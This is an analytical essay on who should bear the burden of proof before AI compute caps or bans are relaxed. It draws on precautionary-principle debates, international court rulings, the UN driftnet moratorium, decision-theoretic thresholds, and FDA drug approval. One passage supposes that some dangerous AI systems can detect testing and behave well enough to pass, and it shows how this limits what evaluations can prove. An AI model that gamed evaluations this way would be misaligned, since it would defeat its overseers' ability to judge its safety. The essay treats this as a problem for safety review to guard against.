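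The argument for a heavier burden of proof that holds up best is that lifting a restriction may be irreversible. Members can raise a cap the following year if they were wrong to keep it, but they may not get the chance to correct the mistake of lifting it. Keeping restrictions can also cause irreversible harm. A patient may die waiting for a treatment, and if a halt scares off investors, as some critics of pausing expect, development may not resume where it stopped. Some relaxations are also easier to reverse than others. Members can reverse a doubling of a cap if the first models trained under it behave badly and remain under their developers' control, but they cannot reverse the publication of a training method. The argument therefore supports a heavier burden for relaxations that nobody can undo and a lighter one for the rest.

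### Sunstein's objection

The most influential critic of the principle is Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In *Precautions & nature* (2008), Sunstein writes that no reasonable person could object to versions like Principle 15. He objects to the strong version, which requires governments to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

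Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that nobody could follow a rule against possible risks, because every option carries some, including doing nothing. Keeping a compute cap, for example, might delay a vaccine, leave the people who defend hospitals and power grids against hackers with weaker tools, or push a government into building a large model in secret, with fewer safeguards than an open project would use. A rule that requires the cap because of a possible risk would therefore also require removing it.

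Sunstein's objection is powerful against a duty to regulate, but less powerful against a burden of proof. Members can follow the rule "if in doubt, the cap stays", or its opposite, without being paralysed. His argument does show that the rule needs a defence. The Wingspread rule places the burden on the "proponent of an activity", but a government that wants to keep the cap is also proposing something, and its proposal may harm other people. Calling one side the proponent and the other the public doesn't explain why only one side must justify the risks it creates.

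Sachs answers that the test could include this trade-off by requiring the proponent of a risky activity to prove that its benefits outweigh its costs, rather than that it has no costs. Brazil could then cite the delayed diagnoses, and would lose only if the comparison remained uncertain. Sachs also concedes that strong precaution should not govern every risk. He thinks it suits cases where people are deeply uncertain about how bad a harm would be or how often it would occur, which fairly describes the argument about advanced AI.

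The economist Alan Randall, as reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a different reply to Sunstein's objection that the principle leads to paralysis. The objection assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. But most versions apply only to serious threats, and past cases suggest that the two kinds of risk are usually unequal. This reply works well for pollution, where one side fears cancer and the other fears lost profits, but less well for AI, because a government that suspects its rival of cheating may regard the cap itself as a threat to national survival. Both sides can then name a catastrophe, and the principle cannot settle which is more credible.

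### Conditions and proportion

Some philosophers have tried to save the principle by limiting when it applies. Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) starts from maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose option A yields 7 units of benefit if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while option B yields 15 and 5 respectively. Maximin selects A, because 6 is more than 5. Maximin would be silly as a general policy, since it gives up a possible 8 units to protect against losing 1, even if the bad case is very unlikely.

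Gardiner therefore uses the rule only under four conditions, which he adapts from the philosopher John Rawls:

- The decision-makers have no reliable way to estimate how likely the outcomes are.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they would reject have unacceptable worst outcomes.
- The threats are realistic, so that a wild fantasy does not count.

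A ban on superintelligence meets some of these conditions quite well. Nobody has a sound method for estimating what a superintelligence would do, and human extinction is an unacceptable outcome. Whether the threat is realistic is more open to dispute, but it is not a fringe worry. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

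The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. People with incurable illnesses may care a great deal about what advanced AI could add. In defence, the economist Jonathan Aldred argues that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could compensate for them. Even then, the cautious option must guarantee an acceptable outcome. If a ban might end in a secret arms race, its worst case is also terrible, and maximin no longer clearly favours it.

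Gardiner's conditions make a weaker case for keeping a cap at 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25. Developers have increased training compute tenfold several times before, so there is at least some record to estimate from. The conditions also suggest a test for lifting restrictions that none of the AI proposals uses. A state could try to show that one of the conditions no longer holds, for instance because researchers had learned to estimate the likelihood of a loss of control. It would need to prove only that the special reason for extreme caution had gone, not that development was safe. The members could then weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way.

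*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues against Gardiner that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than a single decision rule does, and that these practices can't be ranked from weak to strong. A ship's captain who slows down in fog and posts a lookout takes two precautions, and neither is a weaker form of the other.

The philosopher Daniel Steel keeps a single precautionary principle but makes it adjustable. According to the encyclopedia, the user specifies how bad the harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and which precaution follows. The resulting version must be consistent, meaning that it must not also recommend against the precaution it recommends. It must also be efficient, meaning that the user picks the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

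The consistency test addresses Sunstein's problem. Suppose the members require only that a catastrophe be conceivable. The principle then supports a compute cap, because a huge model could conceivably cause a catastrophe, but it also counts against the cap, because a secret arms race under the cap could conceivably cause one too. The members must therefore require stronger evidence, perhaps a scientifically credible account of how the catastrophe would happen, until the principle rules out only one option. If both threats meet every reasonable evidence requirement, Steel's method does not support the cap.

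States that want restrictions relaxed can appeal to the efficiency test. If, after five years, inspectors could monitor large training runs from inside the data centre, and this met the same safety target as the cap while being less burdensome, Steel's principle would favour monitoring. A treaty that used the principle would have to reopen the choice of precaution whenever a less burdensome one became available, and would need to specify who must show that the new one works just as well.

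Steel also argues for precaution from history, since governments have repeatedly responded to threats too late, with serious and lasting harm. When he examined supposed cases of excessive precaution, he found that governments had often imposed no regulation at all, or only a mild and easily reversible one, such as an American warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. He attributes the pattern to politics, because influential parties stand to gain soon while the harms are uncertain or far off. This history is good evidence about whether to adopt a restriction on AI but poorer evidence about whether to keep one, since a worldwide cap would be neither mild nor easy to reverse, and the example of a warning label shows little about what happens when states keep a cap for too long.

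### The case for permission by default

Some critics would place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict technology of any kind. The transhumanist philosopher Max More argues for a "proactionary principle": people should be free to innovate, and anyone who proposes a restriction should account for its harms, including the opportunities it destroys. The policy analyst Adam Thierer has long defended a similar idea, "permissionless innovation", under which experiments with new technology go ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this reasoning to AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He counted the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress, wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths a form of murder.

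Rhetoric aside, More makes a serious argument about evidence. He points out that people did not understand the most important inventions well when they first appeared. If that is true of AI, a state that wants restrictions relaxed can never list the best consequences of relaxing them, and any test that compares known benefits with feared harms will be biased towards restriction. But the same ignorance applies to the harms, since nobody could have listed all the dangers of a new technology when it first appeared either.

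Permission by default also relies on trial and error, in which people try something, notice the damage and fix it. This has worked for many technologies and is probably the right approach for most uses of AI. But it depends on the damage being small enough to fix, which is what the two sides dispute about superintelligence. The argument is also harder to use against an existing treaty, because the states that signed it have presumably already accepted some case that harm is likely enough to justify it. Advocates of permission by default could reasonably demand that members re-examine that case when the evidence changes, but they would need a further argument to show that the treaty should expire merely because time has passed.

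### What international judges have said

International courts have had two good opportunities to decide whether precaution moves the burden of proof. They ruled on it in only one.

In 1974 the International Court of Justice ended New Zealand's case against French nuclear tests in the Pacific because France had promised to stop testing in the atmosphere. The Court allowed New Zealand to return if anything affected the basis of its judgment. New Zealand tried to do so in 1995, when France prepared a new series of underground tests, but the judges refused by 12 votes to 3. As the United Nations' *Request for an Examination of the Situation* explains, they held that only new tests in the atmosphere would have affected the basis of the 1974 judgment, so they did not decide who had to prove what about the underground tests.

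Weeramantry did address it in his dissent. France had allowed only three limited scientific missions to Mururoa, the atoll where it carried out most of the tests, and none to neighbouring Fangataufa, where the larger explosions had taken place. One of the missions, led by the explorer Jacques Cousteau, concluded that radioactive material could leak out within 100 to 300 years. France replied that the tests were safe and that Mururoa had less radioactivity than New Zealand. Weeramantry thought the available science could not settle whether the rock could withstand a thousand more explosions or was close to collapse.

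He wrote that the judges could either require New Zealand to produce a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to support its claim unless France answered it, or presume that the tests were dangerous until France proved otherwise. He considered the second approach well enough established in international law for the Court to use, but he chose the first and found that New Zealand had made such a case. Supporters of reversing the burden of proof like to quote him, but he did not need to reverse it to reach this finding. His approach would in practice divide the burden between the two sides, because he also wrote that once there is a prima facie case of danger, those who say an activity is safe must establish that it is.

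Weeramantry cited a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, which had not yet entered into force, as an example of states agreeing to reverse the burden of proof. France and the United Kingdom wanted to keep the option of dumping low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste at sea, and the convention required them to report scientific studies showing that dumping would not endanger people or marine life. This is a closer precedent for an AI treaty than the nuclear tests are, because both governments had signed a text that put the burden on the states asking for permission. They gave up the option in 1998.

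In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the full International Court of Justice considered whether a precautionary approach reverses the burden of proof. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on a river the countries share. It argued that their 1975 treaty took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay should have to prove that the operating mill would do no significant damage. Uruguay answered that a treaty would have to reverse the burden explicitly. The Court accepted that a precautionary approach might help in interpreting the treaty, but held that it did not reverse the burden of proof. Argentina had to establish the facts it alleged, although Uruguay was expected to co-operate by providing evidence it held. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its procedural duty to co-operate while planning the mills, but not its substantive duties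 to protect the river.

Judge Cançado Trindade, in *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*, could not understand why his colleagues had declined to discuss the precautionary principle at greater length when both countries had invoked it. His complaint has some scholarly merit, but the judgment makes it clear enough that treaty drafters who want a special burden of proof should write it into the treaty.

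The ruling is also less of a setback for supporters of AI restrictions than it looks. The Court applied the ordinary rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it. In a dispute over whether to raise a cap, the state asserting that development has become safe enough would normally bring the claim, so it would bear the burden of proof. If the cap were about to expire and its supporters had to ask for a renewal, the same rule would put the burden on them.

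Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI development. They start from a risk of human extinction that experts cannot quantify but generally do not put at zero. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, so states cannot use this uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which obliges governments to take positive steps to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them.

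If Druzin and colleagues are right, the members of a treaty could not lift a restriction without replacing it. But a duty to regulate does not require states to keep any particular rule, so they might satisfy it with audits and inspections after raising the cap. The step from uncertainty to duty also resembles Principle 15, which does not shift the burden of proof, and the legal status of the precautionary principle remains in dispute, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. A government that wanted relaxation could even invoke the right to life itself, by arguing that the cap was keeping life-saving treatments from people.

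### A relief clause that nobody used

States have at least once written a burden of proof into a moratorium and then had to apply it. In the 1980s more than a thousand vessels fished the high seas with driftnets, some over 48 kilometres long. The nets hang in the water like curtains and entangle whatever swims into them, including dolphins, turtles and seabirds. In December 1989 the UN General Assembly's resolution 44/225, *Large-scale pelagic driftnet fishing and its impact on the living marine resources*, recommended moratoria on all such fishing by 30 June 1992.

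Under the resolution's relief clause, a region could avoid the moratorium, or have it lifted, if it had effective conservation measures to prevent "unacceptable impact" from the nets. Those measures had to be based on statistically sound analysis made jointly by the states concerned with the region's fisheries. The moratorium was therefore the default, and anyone who wanted to continue fishing with the nets needed evidence good enough to prevent it. The Assembly also asked the driftnet fleets to help collect the data and interested states to review it by 30 June 1991.

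The clause named no body to judge the analysis, gave no voting rule for states that disagreed, and set no limit on dolphin deaths. Since the analysis had to be joint, a coastal state that opposed driftnets could presumably block relief by refusing to agree with it. ICCAT (1990), the commission that manages Atlantic tuna, repeated the relief clause. It also noted that vessels might move to the Atlantic from the South Pacific, where the Assembly wanted driftnet fishing to stop a year earlier.

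The evidence on drift-net fishing came mostly from the North Pacific, where fishing nations and their critics gathered data together. Scientists reviewed it in Sidney, Canada, in June 1991, and it went before a symposium in Tokyo that November. In December, the UN General Assembly's *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (1991), or resolution 46/215, recorded that some members had reviewed the best available data and "failed to conclude" that the practice had no adverse impact threatening conservation. The resolution did not record that anyone had proved such an impact, and a rule that favours restriction in case of doubt did not require that proof.

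The Assembly also changed how it described the test. In 1989 the fleets' supporters had to show that conservation measures could prevent an unacceptable impact. In 1991 the Assembly said the evidence had not shown that the impact could be *fully* prevented. A fishery that killed a small, sustainable number of dolphins might have passed the 1989 test but would have failed the 1991 one. The data may have been bad enough for the nets to fail both, but the resolution gives no figures to check this.

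Resolution 46/215 called for fishing effort to fall by half by 30 June 1992, the original deadline, and for a complete global moratorium on the high seas by the end of that year. This gave the fleets six more months for part of their fishing, but the new resolution did not repeat the relief clause. One could argue, though not strongly, that the clause survived because the Assembly also called on states to implement the 1989 resolution. In practice the moratorium became permanent, and the UN General Assembly's *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing, unauthorized fishing in zones of national jurisdiction* (1998) reaffirmed the 1991 text.

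A government deciding whether to accept a cap on AI would have reason to study this history, because it might be promised relief in return for good evidence, and the other members could then change the test after the evidence had arrived. To make the promise credible, a treaty would need to name the reviewers, fix the threshold in advance, and make both as hard to change as the cap. Even then, AI developers would find it harder to produce the evidence than the driftnet fleets did. The fleets were still fishing while scientists collected the data, whereas a developer bound by a compute cap cannot train the larger models whose safety it is supposed to demonstrate.

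## How strong the proof should be

The UN General Assembly never said how many dolphin deaths it would accept, so the driftnet fleets could not know how strong their evidence had to be. Members of an AI treaty could set the standard of proof in advance, based on the harm that would result from wrongly lifting a restriction or wrongly keeping it.

### A threshold from two costs

Let p be the probability that lifting a restriction leads to catastrophe, L the loss if it does, and B the gain from lifting now if it does not. Keeping the restriction counts as zero. Lifting gains B with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so it is better on average when (1 − p)B is greater than pL. This is the same as

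p < B/(B + L)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B. If L is 1,000 and B is 1, members should lift the restriction when p is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, which means they would need to be about 99.9% confident of safety. If the two errors were equally bad, anything above 50% would be enough, as in the "more likely than not" standard of civil courts. A 95% standard is right if the catastrophe is 19 times as bad as the delay.

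A ratio of a thousand has some basis in mortality figures. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), or some 62 million a year. If lifting a restriction would prevent one in eight of those deaths, a year's delay would result in nearly 8 million deaths, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about a thousand times as many. Raising a compute cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP would presumably save far fewer people, which would make the threshold stricter, but the worst plausible accident might also be much smaller than extinction, which would make it looser. A developer that would keep much of B and bear little of L has a reason to want an even looser threshold.

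### How much evidence that takes

Suppose reviewers start by estimating a 10% chance that a proposed relaxation is dangerous, and they have a test that safe systems pass 90% of the time and dangerous ones pass 20% of the time. Of 10,000 systems, 1,000 would be dangerous and 9,000 safe. The table shows how many of each would pass every test.

| Passes in a row | Dangerous systems left | Safe systems left | Chance of danger |
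|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 200 | 8,100 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 40 | 7,290 | 0.55% |
| 3 | 8 | 6,561 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 5,905 | 0.03% |

Three passes just miss the 0.1% threshold, so a system needs four, but about a third of safe systems fail at least one of four tests. A sensible treaty would let them try again but still count the failure. One failure multiplies the odds of danger by eight, but a system with five passes and one failure would be back under the threshold, at 0.05%.

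The starting estimate matters less than the quality of the test. Reviewers who began at 50% would want five passes, and those who began at 1% would want two. If dangerous systems passed half the time instead of a fifth of the time, it would take nine passes.

All this assumes that the tests are independent, so that a dangerous system that passes one is no more likely to pass the next. Real tests often share a weakness. Suppose 5% of dangerous systems can tell when they are being tested and always behave well enough to pass, while the rest pass often enough to keep the overall pass rate for dangerous systems at 20%. One pass still leaves a 2.4% chance that the system is dangerous, but three passes leave 0.81% instead of 0.12%, four leave 0.85%, and ten leave 1.6%. The chance rises after the third pass because an honest, safe system fails one test in ten, while a dangerous system that can detect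 testing never fails.

Reviewers cannot reach 0.1% with this test alone, however many times a system passes it. Four passes would be enough only if fewer than about 0.4% of dangerous systems could fool every test, and reviewers would need separate evidence of that. A second kind of test with different weaknesses would therefore help much more than a fifth run of the first, though whether anyone can build such tests for advanced AI is a separate question.

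### Danger under the restriction

The simple formula treats keeping the restriction as safe. But a secret project, or a state outside the treaty, might cause the same catastrophe while the members wait. Let r be the part of that risk that lifting would remove, for example because open projects with better safeguards would take the place of secret ones. Lifting is then better when

p < (B + rL)/(B + L)

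If L is 1,000 and B is 1, an r of only 0.1% doubles the threshold to 0.2%, and three passes are enough. An r of 1% raises the threshold to 1.1%, and two passes are enough. Risks that would remain after the restriction is lifted do not belong in r. If a secret laboratory would be just as reckless after the cap rose, its existence is not a reason to raise the cap. The same is true of dangers from models already in use.

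This risk may grow with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so by month 24 the follower would need less than six. The leader has less time to notice and respond, and has to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months.

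The inputs are illustrative, so the exact month means little, but a standard of proof that suits the first year of a treaty may be too strict by the third. Measures other than relaxing the restrictions can also prolong the agreement. In the same example, halving the cost of monitoring keeps it worthwhile until month 31.8, and verified safety research by both countries keeps it worthwhile until month 25.5. A state that cites secret projects as a reason to raise the cap should have to explain why better inspections would not be enough.

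### The cost and value of waiting

B is the gain from lifting now, so it depends on how soon the members would reconsider after a refusal. Refusing forgoes one year of benefits if they will reconsider in a year, and 20 years of benefits if they won't reconsider for 20. The longer wait raises the threshold from 0.1% to about 2%, so two passes would be enough instead of four. A treaty with frequent reviews can therefore justify a stricter standard than one that rarely reconsiders.

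Waiting also has value if members expect to learn more and cannot undo a mistake. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, made this argument in 1974. A government that preserves a valley can still dam it later, whereas flooding it is permanent. Preserving it is therefore worth more than a simple comparison of average costs and benefits suggests.

Suppose a relaxation has a 99% chance of being safe and bringing benefits of 1 unit a year for 20 years, and a 1% chance of being unsafe and causing a loss of 1,000 units.

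| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Never lift | 0 |
| Lift now | 9.8 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then lift | 8.8 |
| Wait a year, run the test once, lift only if the system passes | 14.9 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, lift only if it is safe | 18.8 |
| Lift now, when members can reverse a mistake at a cost of 10 | 19.7 |

Waiting for even one imperfect test is better than lifting the restriction now, which is much better than never lifting it. A state that wants relaxation could base its case on the second comparison alone. If members can easily reverse the step, they should take it at once, despite the same 1% chance of danger. Otherwise Stewart's point about learning applies, and a state that wants to keep the restriction for another year should be able to say what members will learn in that time.

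Economists disagree about how society learns about the risks of AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that society should adopt a technology like AI gradually while it learns about the risks, which in the paper's model happens simply as time passes. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that people discover harms only by using the technology, which can favour faster adoption.

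Suppose a technology offers a benefit of 1 and possible damage of 10 in each of two periods, with the second period counting for 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of damage is below 10%. In Gans's model, if users can abandon the technology once they see damage, it is worth trying at up to 17%, because the first period serves as an experiment. (The 17% corrects an apparent sign error in Gans's draft, which prints a minus where the payoffs imply a plus.) If users can't abandon it, full adoption makes sense only below 5.5%. Gans has in mind harms that society would survive, such as misinformation and job losses, so his reasoning suits doubling a compute cap much better than ending a ban on superintelligence.

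Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a developer chooses how far to scale up a technology that it can never scale back, and may know more than the regulator or care less about harm to others. They prove that an "adaptive speed limit", a cap that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in, gives the best guarantee against the worst case. Among the rules with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator never has a reason to drop halfway. That would matter to a state worried that the others will change the test, as the General Assembly did with driftnets. But the proof assumes a single regulator with society's interests at heart, which does not describe a council of rival governments.

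Koh and Sanguanmoo also do not assume that the two sources of information are independent, because a later discovery can change what earlier results meant. If researchers found out in year three that models had been recognising the tests all along, the passes from years one and two would all lose most of their value.

### What the burden still decides

*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) asks how strong the evidence should be when an official decides whether to permit something in future, such as a merger or a nuclear plant. It explains that the answer depends on how common harmful applications are, how well the evidence separates them from harmless ones, and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The "more likely than not" rule ignores the last of these. A driving examiner, for example, should be surer of the competence of someone who will drive lorries full of hazardous substances than of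 an ordinary motorist's, because a mistake could do more harm.

Kaplow calls the default "immaterial" in this setting, apart from ties. This is because the threshold determines the outcome, whichever side bears the burden. Suppose the threshold is a 0.1% chance of danger and reviewers put the chance at 0.5%. If a state that wants relaxation bears the burden, it must show that the chance is below 0.1%, and it fails. If its opponents bear the burden, they must show that the chance is at least 0.1%, and they succeed, so the cap stays in both cases.

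In the earlier example, a 95% standard gave opposite results under the two rules because the side with the burden had to reach 95%. That standard treats mistaken lifting as 19 times as bad as mistaken retention under one rule and the reverse under the other, and members can't consistently believe both. Once they agree on how bad each mistake is, the burden of persuasion decides the outcome only if the reviewers cannot settle on a probability or the delegates ignore it when they vote.

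The burden of production still matters a lot. Kaplow mostly leaves it to other economists, but he notes that the cost of applying deters people who have little to gain, and that the threshold affects how much evidence the parties gather. Both points apply to a compute cap. If four good tests cost a billion dollars, a large AI company may pay for them, but a country that wants better hospital software may not. Since a higher cap would benefit every developer, each also has a reason to let another pay for the tests.

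If nobody presents evidence, the members have only their starting estimate to go on. They should keep the cap if that estimate is 10%, which is a hundred times the threshold, and raise it if the estimate is 0.05%. Under a sunset clause, the cap expires in both cases unless they vote to renew it, so a lack of evidence puts those who want to keep it at a disadvantage.

The side that loses if no evidence is presented has a reason to present some, but not to present all of it. A dangerous system passes the test a fifth of the time, so a developer that tested one 20 times would get about four passes. If it reported only those, reviewers would calculate a 0.03% chance of danger for a system that had failed 16 times. A government that opposes relaxation can also mislead reviewers by withholding its own reassuring results. Reviewers can discourage this by assuming that missing results are unfavorable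 to whoever holds them, but some states will have honest military or commercial reasons for secrecy. Registering every test before it starts would address the problem more directly, because reviewers would see that 16 results were missing.

### Why economic models disagree

Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the risks widely known, now argues that even high risks are often worth taking. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it, and counts only people alive today, who have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they would live another 1,400 years on average. A successful launch therefore gains 1,360 years per person, and a catastrophe loses 40. The threshold formula gives 1,360/1,400, so launching is better if the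 chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) gets much lower figures in most cases. He supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends heavily on risk aversion, which here means how quickly extra income stops making people better off.

| Model | Benefit if all goes well | Highest acceptable risk |
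|---|---|---|
| Jones, high risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | 1.9% |
| Jones, moderate risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% |
| Jones, low risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | 35% |
| Jones, high risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 26.5% |
| Bostrom | 60 years of life left instead of 40 | 33% |
| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life left instead of 40 | 97% |

With high risk aversion, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 2.6%, because a very rich person gains little from more money but could still lose their life. Extra years of life don't lose their value this way, so halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 1.9% to 26.5%. Jones and Bostrom therefore differ mostly because they expect AI to extend life by different amounts.

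These answers all assume a choice between launching now and never launching, which treaty members seldom face. When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, his results become more cautious. For a starting risk of 50%, his formula gives a wait of about nine years if safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year. It gives no wait if the reduction is 1% a year, because progress is too slow to make waiting worthwhile, and a wait of less than two years if it is 90%, because progress is so fast that a longer wait is unnecessary.

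Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system. He would therefore move quickly until then and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a version with repeated safety tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance.

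*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes a stronger case for delay. In its scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If developers first put all their computing power into safety research, then catch up using the larger supply of chips they have by then, the risk falls to 8%, which is still 80 times the 0.1% threshold. No milestone arrives more than a year late, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The result depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured, and the 75% figure is a judgment taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

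Gan and Bostrom disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If a year's delay cut the risk from 75% to 8%, and further delay kept cutting it at the same rate, the best delay under Bostrom's formula would be about 23 months. They differ mainly over how fast safety work reduces the risk, and Gan leaves out the people who die of other causes during the delay.

Models like these can also be fragile. Houlden (2024), in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, extended Jones's model to allow for pauses, and in August 2025 reported an error in the code. In the corrected version, pausing is optimal in some cases.

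The larger dispute is about whose lives count. Bostrom leaves out future generations, though he told readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong that he would not argue that leaving them out is correct. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. One defence of the omission, from the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is that voters and governments rarely give much weight to people who might be born thousands of years from now. That describes politics accurately, but it doesn't show that a treaty on extinction should ignore those people. In any case, the 97% figure is of little use for judging a request to raise a compute cap tenfold, since nobody expects that step alone to bring 1,400 years of life.

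### When the loss is almost unlimited

Counting future generations creates the opposite problem. If extinction would also prevent billions of future lives, L may be a million or a billion times B, and the threshold falls almost to zero. Jones similarly finds that no risk is acceptable, even for infinite wealth, when he stops discounting the future and assumes that AI does not lengthen lives. On this view, no real evidence could be strong enough to lift restrictions on dangerous AI, so all such restrictions would be permanent.

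The amount of evidence needed grows much more slowly than L. With the test described earlier and a 10% starting chance of danger, a ratio of a million requires eight independent passes and a ratio of a billion requires 13. But if 5% of dangerous systems can fool every test, no number of passes is enough to reach the threshold for even a ratio of a thousand.

A second reply is that future people would also share the benefits. When Jones assumes that AI halves the death rate and gives the future nearly full weight, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. Bostrom argues that a short pause might become a permanent ban. If such a ban would forfeit even a tenth of what extinction would destroy, B would be a tenth of L and the threshold would be about 9%. But this threshold applies only if a refusal is permanent, and if the members will vote again in two years, refusing now delays the benefits by only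 two years.

The better reply is that restrictions also carry a risk of catastrophe. As L grows, the threshold (B + rL)/(B + L) approaches r, not zero. If keeping the cap carries an extra 1% chance of the same disaster, members should accept any relaxation with a risk below 1%, however much they value the future. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs AI risk against other dangers in this way and finds that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

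This rules out a demand for absolute certainty, but it also gives the parties a new point to dispute. A state that cannot show that p is small can claim that r is large, and evidence about other countries' secret projects is likely to be even worse than evidence about models not yet trained.

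## Drug approval as a model

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must first prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. Some form of this rule has existed since 1938. Economists have since debated its drawbacks, and courts have settled many questions that the AI treaty proposals leave open.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

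A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. Before testing it on people, the company sends the FDA the results and a plan for the trial, which an ethics board must also approve. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA stops it, and the FDA may do so solely because it has too little information to judge the risks.

Trials usually have three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, most of them healthy, take the drug so that doctors can look for side effects and find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and gives a first indication of whether the drug works. In phase 3, researchers randomly assign several hundred to several thousand patients to the drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. Roughly one drug in ten that enters phase 1 reaches the market.

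The company then applies for approval. Under U.S. Congress' *P.L. 75–717* (1938), as since amended, nobody may ship a new drug across state lines without it. The company needs adequate tests of safety and "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The legal definition of such evidence, quoted in *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson*, is well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. The experts do not all have to agree, so this test is easier to meet than the broad scientific consensus called for in the Statement on Superintelligence.

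Doubt about a drug's safety counts against the company. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) allows the FDA to refuse a drug if there is "insufficient information" to determine whether it is safe, so reviewers do not have to find a danger. They aim to decide in about ten months, or six for priority drugs, but the drug stays off the market if they are late.

After approval, the company must report serious unexpected side effects within 15 days and may have to run more studies, because trials miss rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a three-in-four chance of recording no such deaths.

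| Stage | What the company must do | If the FDA does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing in people | Submit laboratory and animal results and a trial plan | The trial can begin after 30 days |
| Approval | Show safety and substantial evidence of effectiveness | The drug stays off the market |
| After approval | Report side effects and run any required studies | The drug stays on the market |

The company has to produce evidence at every stage, but the default outcome favours it at the first and last.

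### How makers came to bear the burden

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes regulating AI models much as the American government regulates aircraft. It also describes the case that led to the 1938 law. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, that contained the poison diethylene glycol. The company had checked the flavour, appearance and smell but not the toxicity, and more than 100 people died. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress then required makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

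The 1938 law still favoured the maker if the FDA was slow, because an application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected. When a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. (The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would let its agency extend its 30-day deadline in a similar way.) Meanwhile, the company had supplied the drug to more than a thousand doctors for what it called clinical trials, which the law barely regulated. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad and 17 in the United States.

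In 1962 Congress required drug makers to prove that a drug was effective, in addition to proving that it was safe. It also gave the FDA more control over trials and reversed the default, so a drug stayed off the market until the agency approved it.

The new requirement also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938, but their makers had two years to prepare. After that, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970), the agency could withdraw an approval if new information, considered with the old, showed a lack of substantial evidence of effectiveness. It first had to give notice and offer a hearing, and the drug stayed on sale in the meantime.

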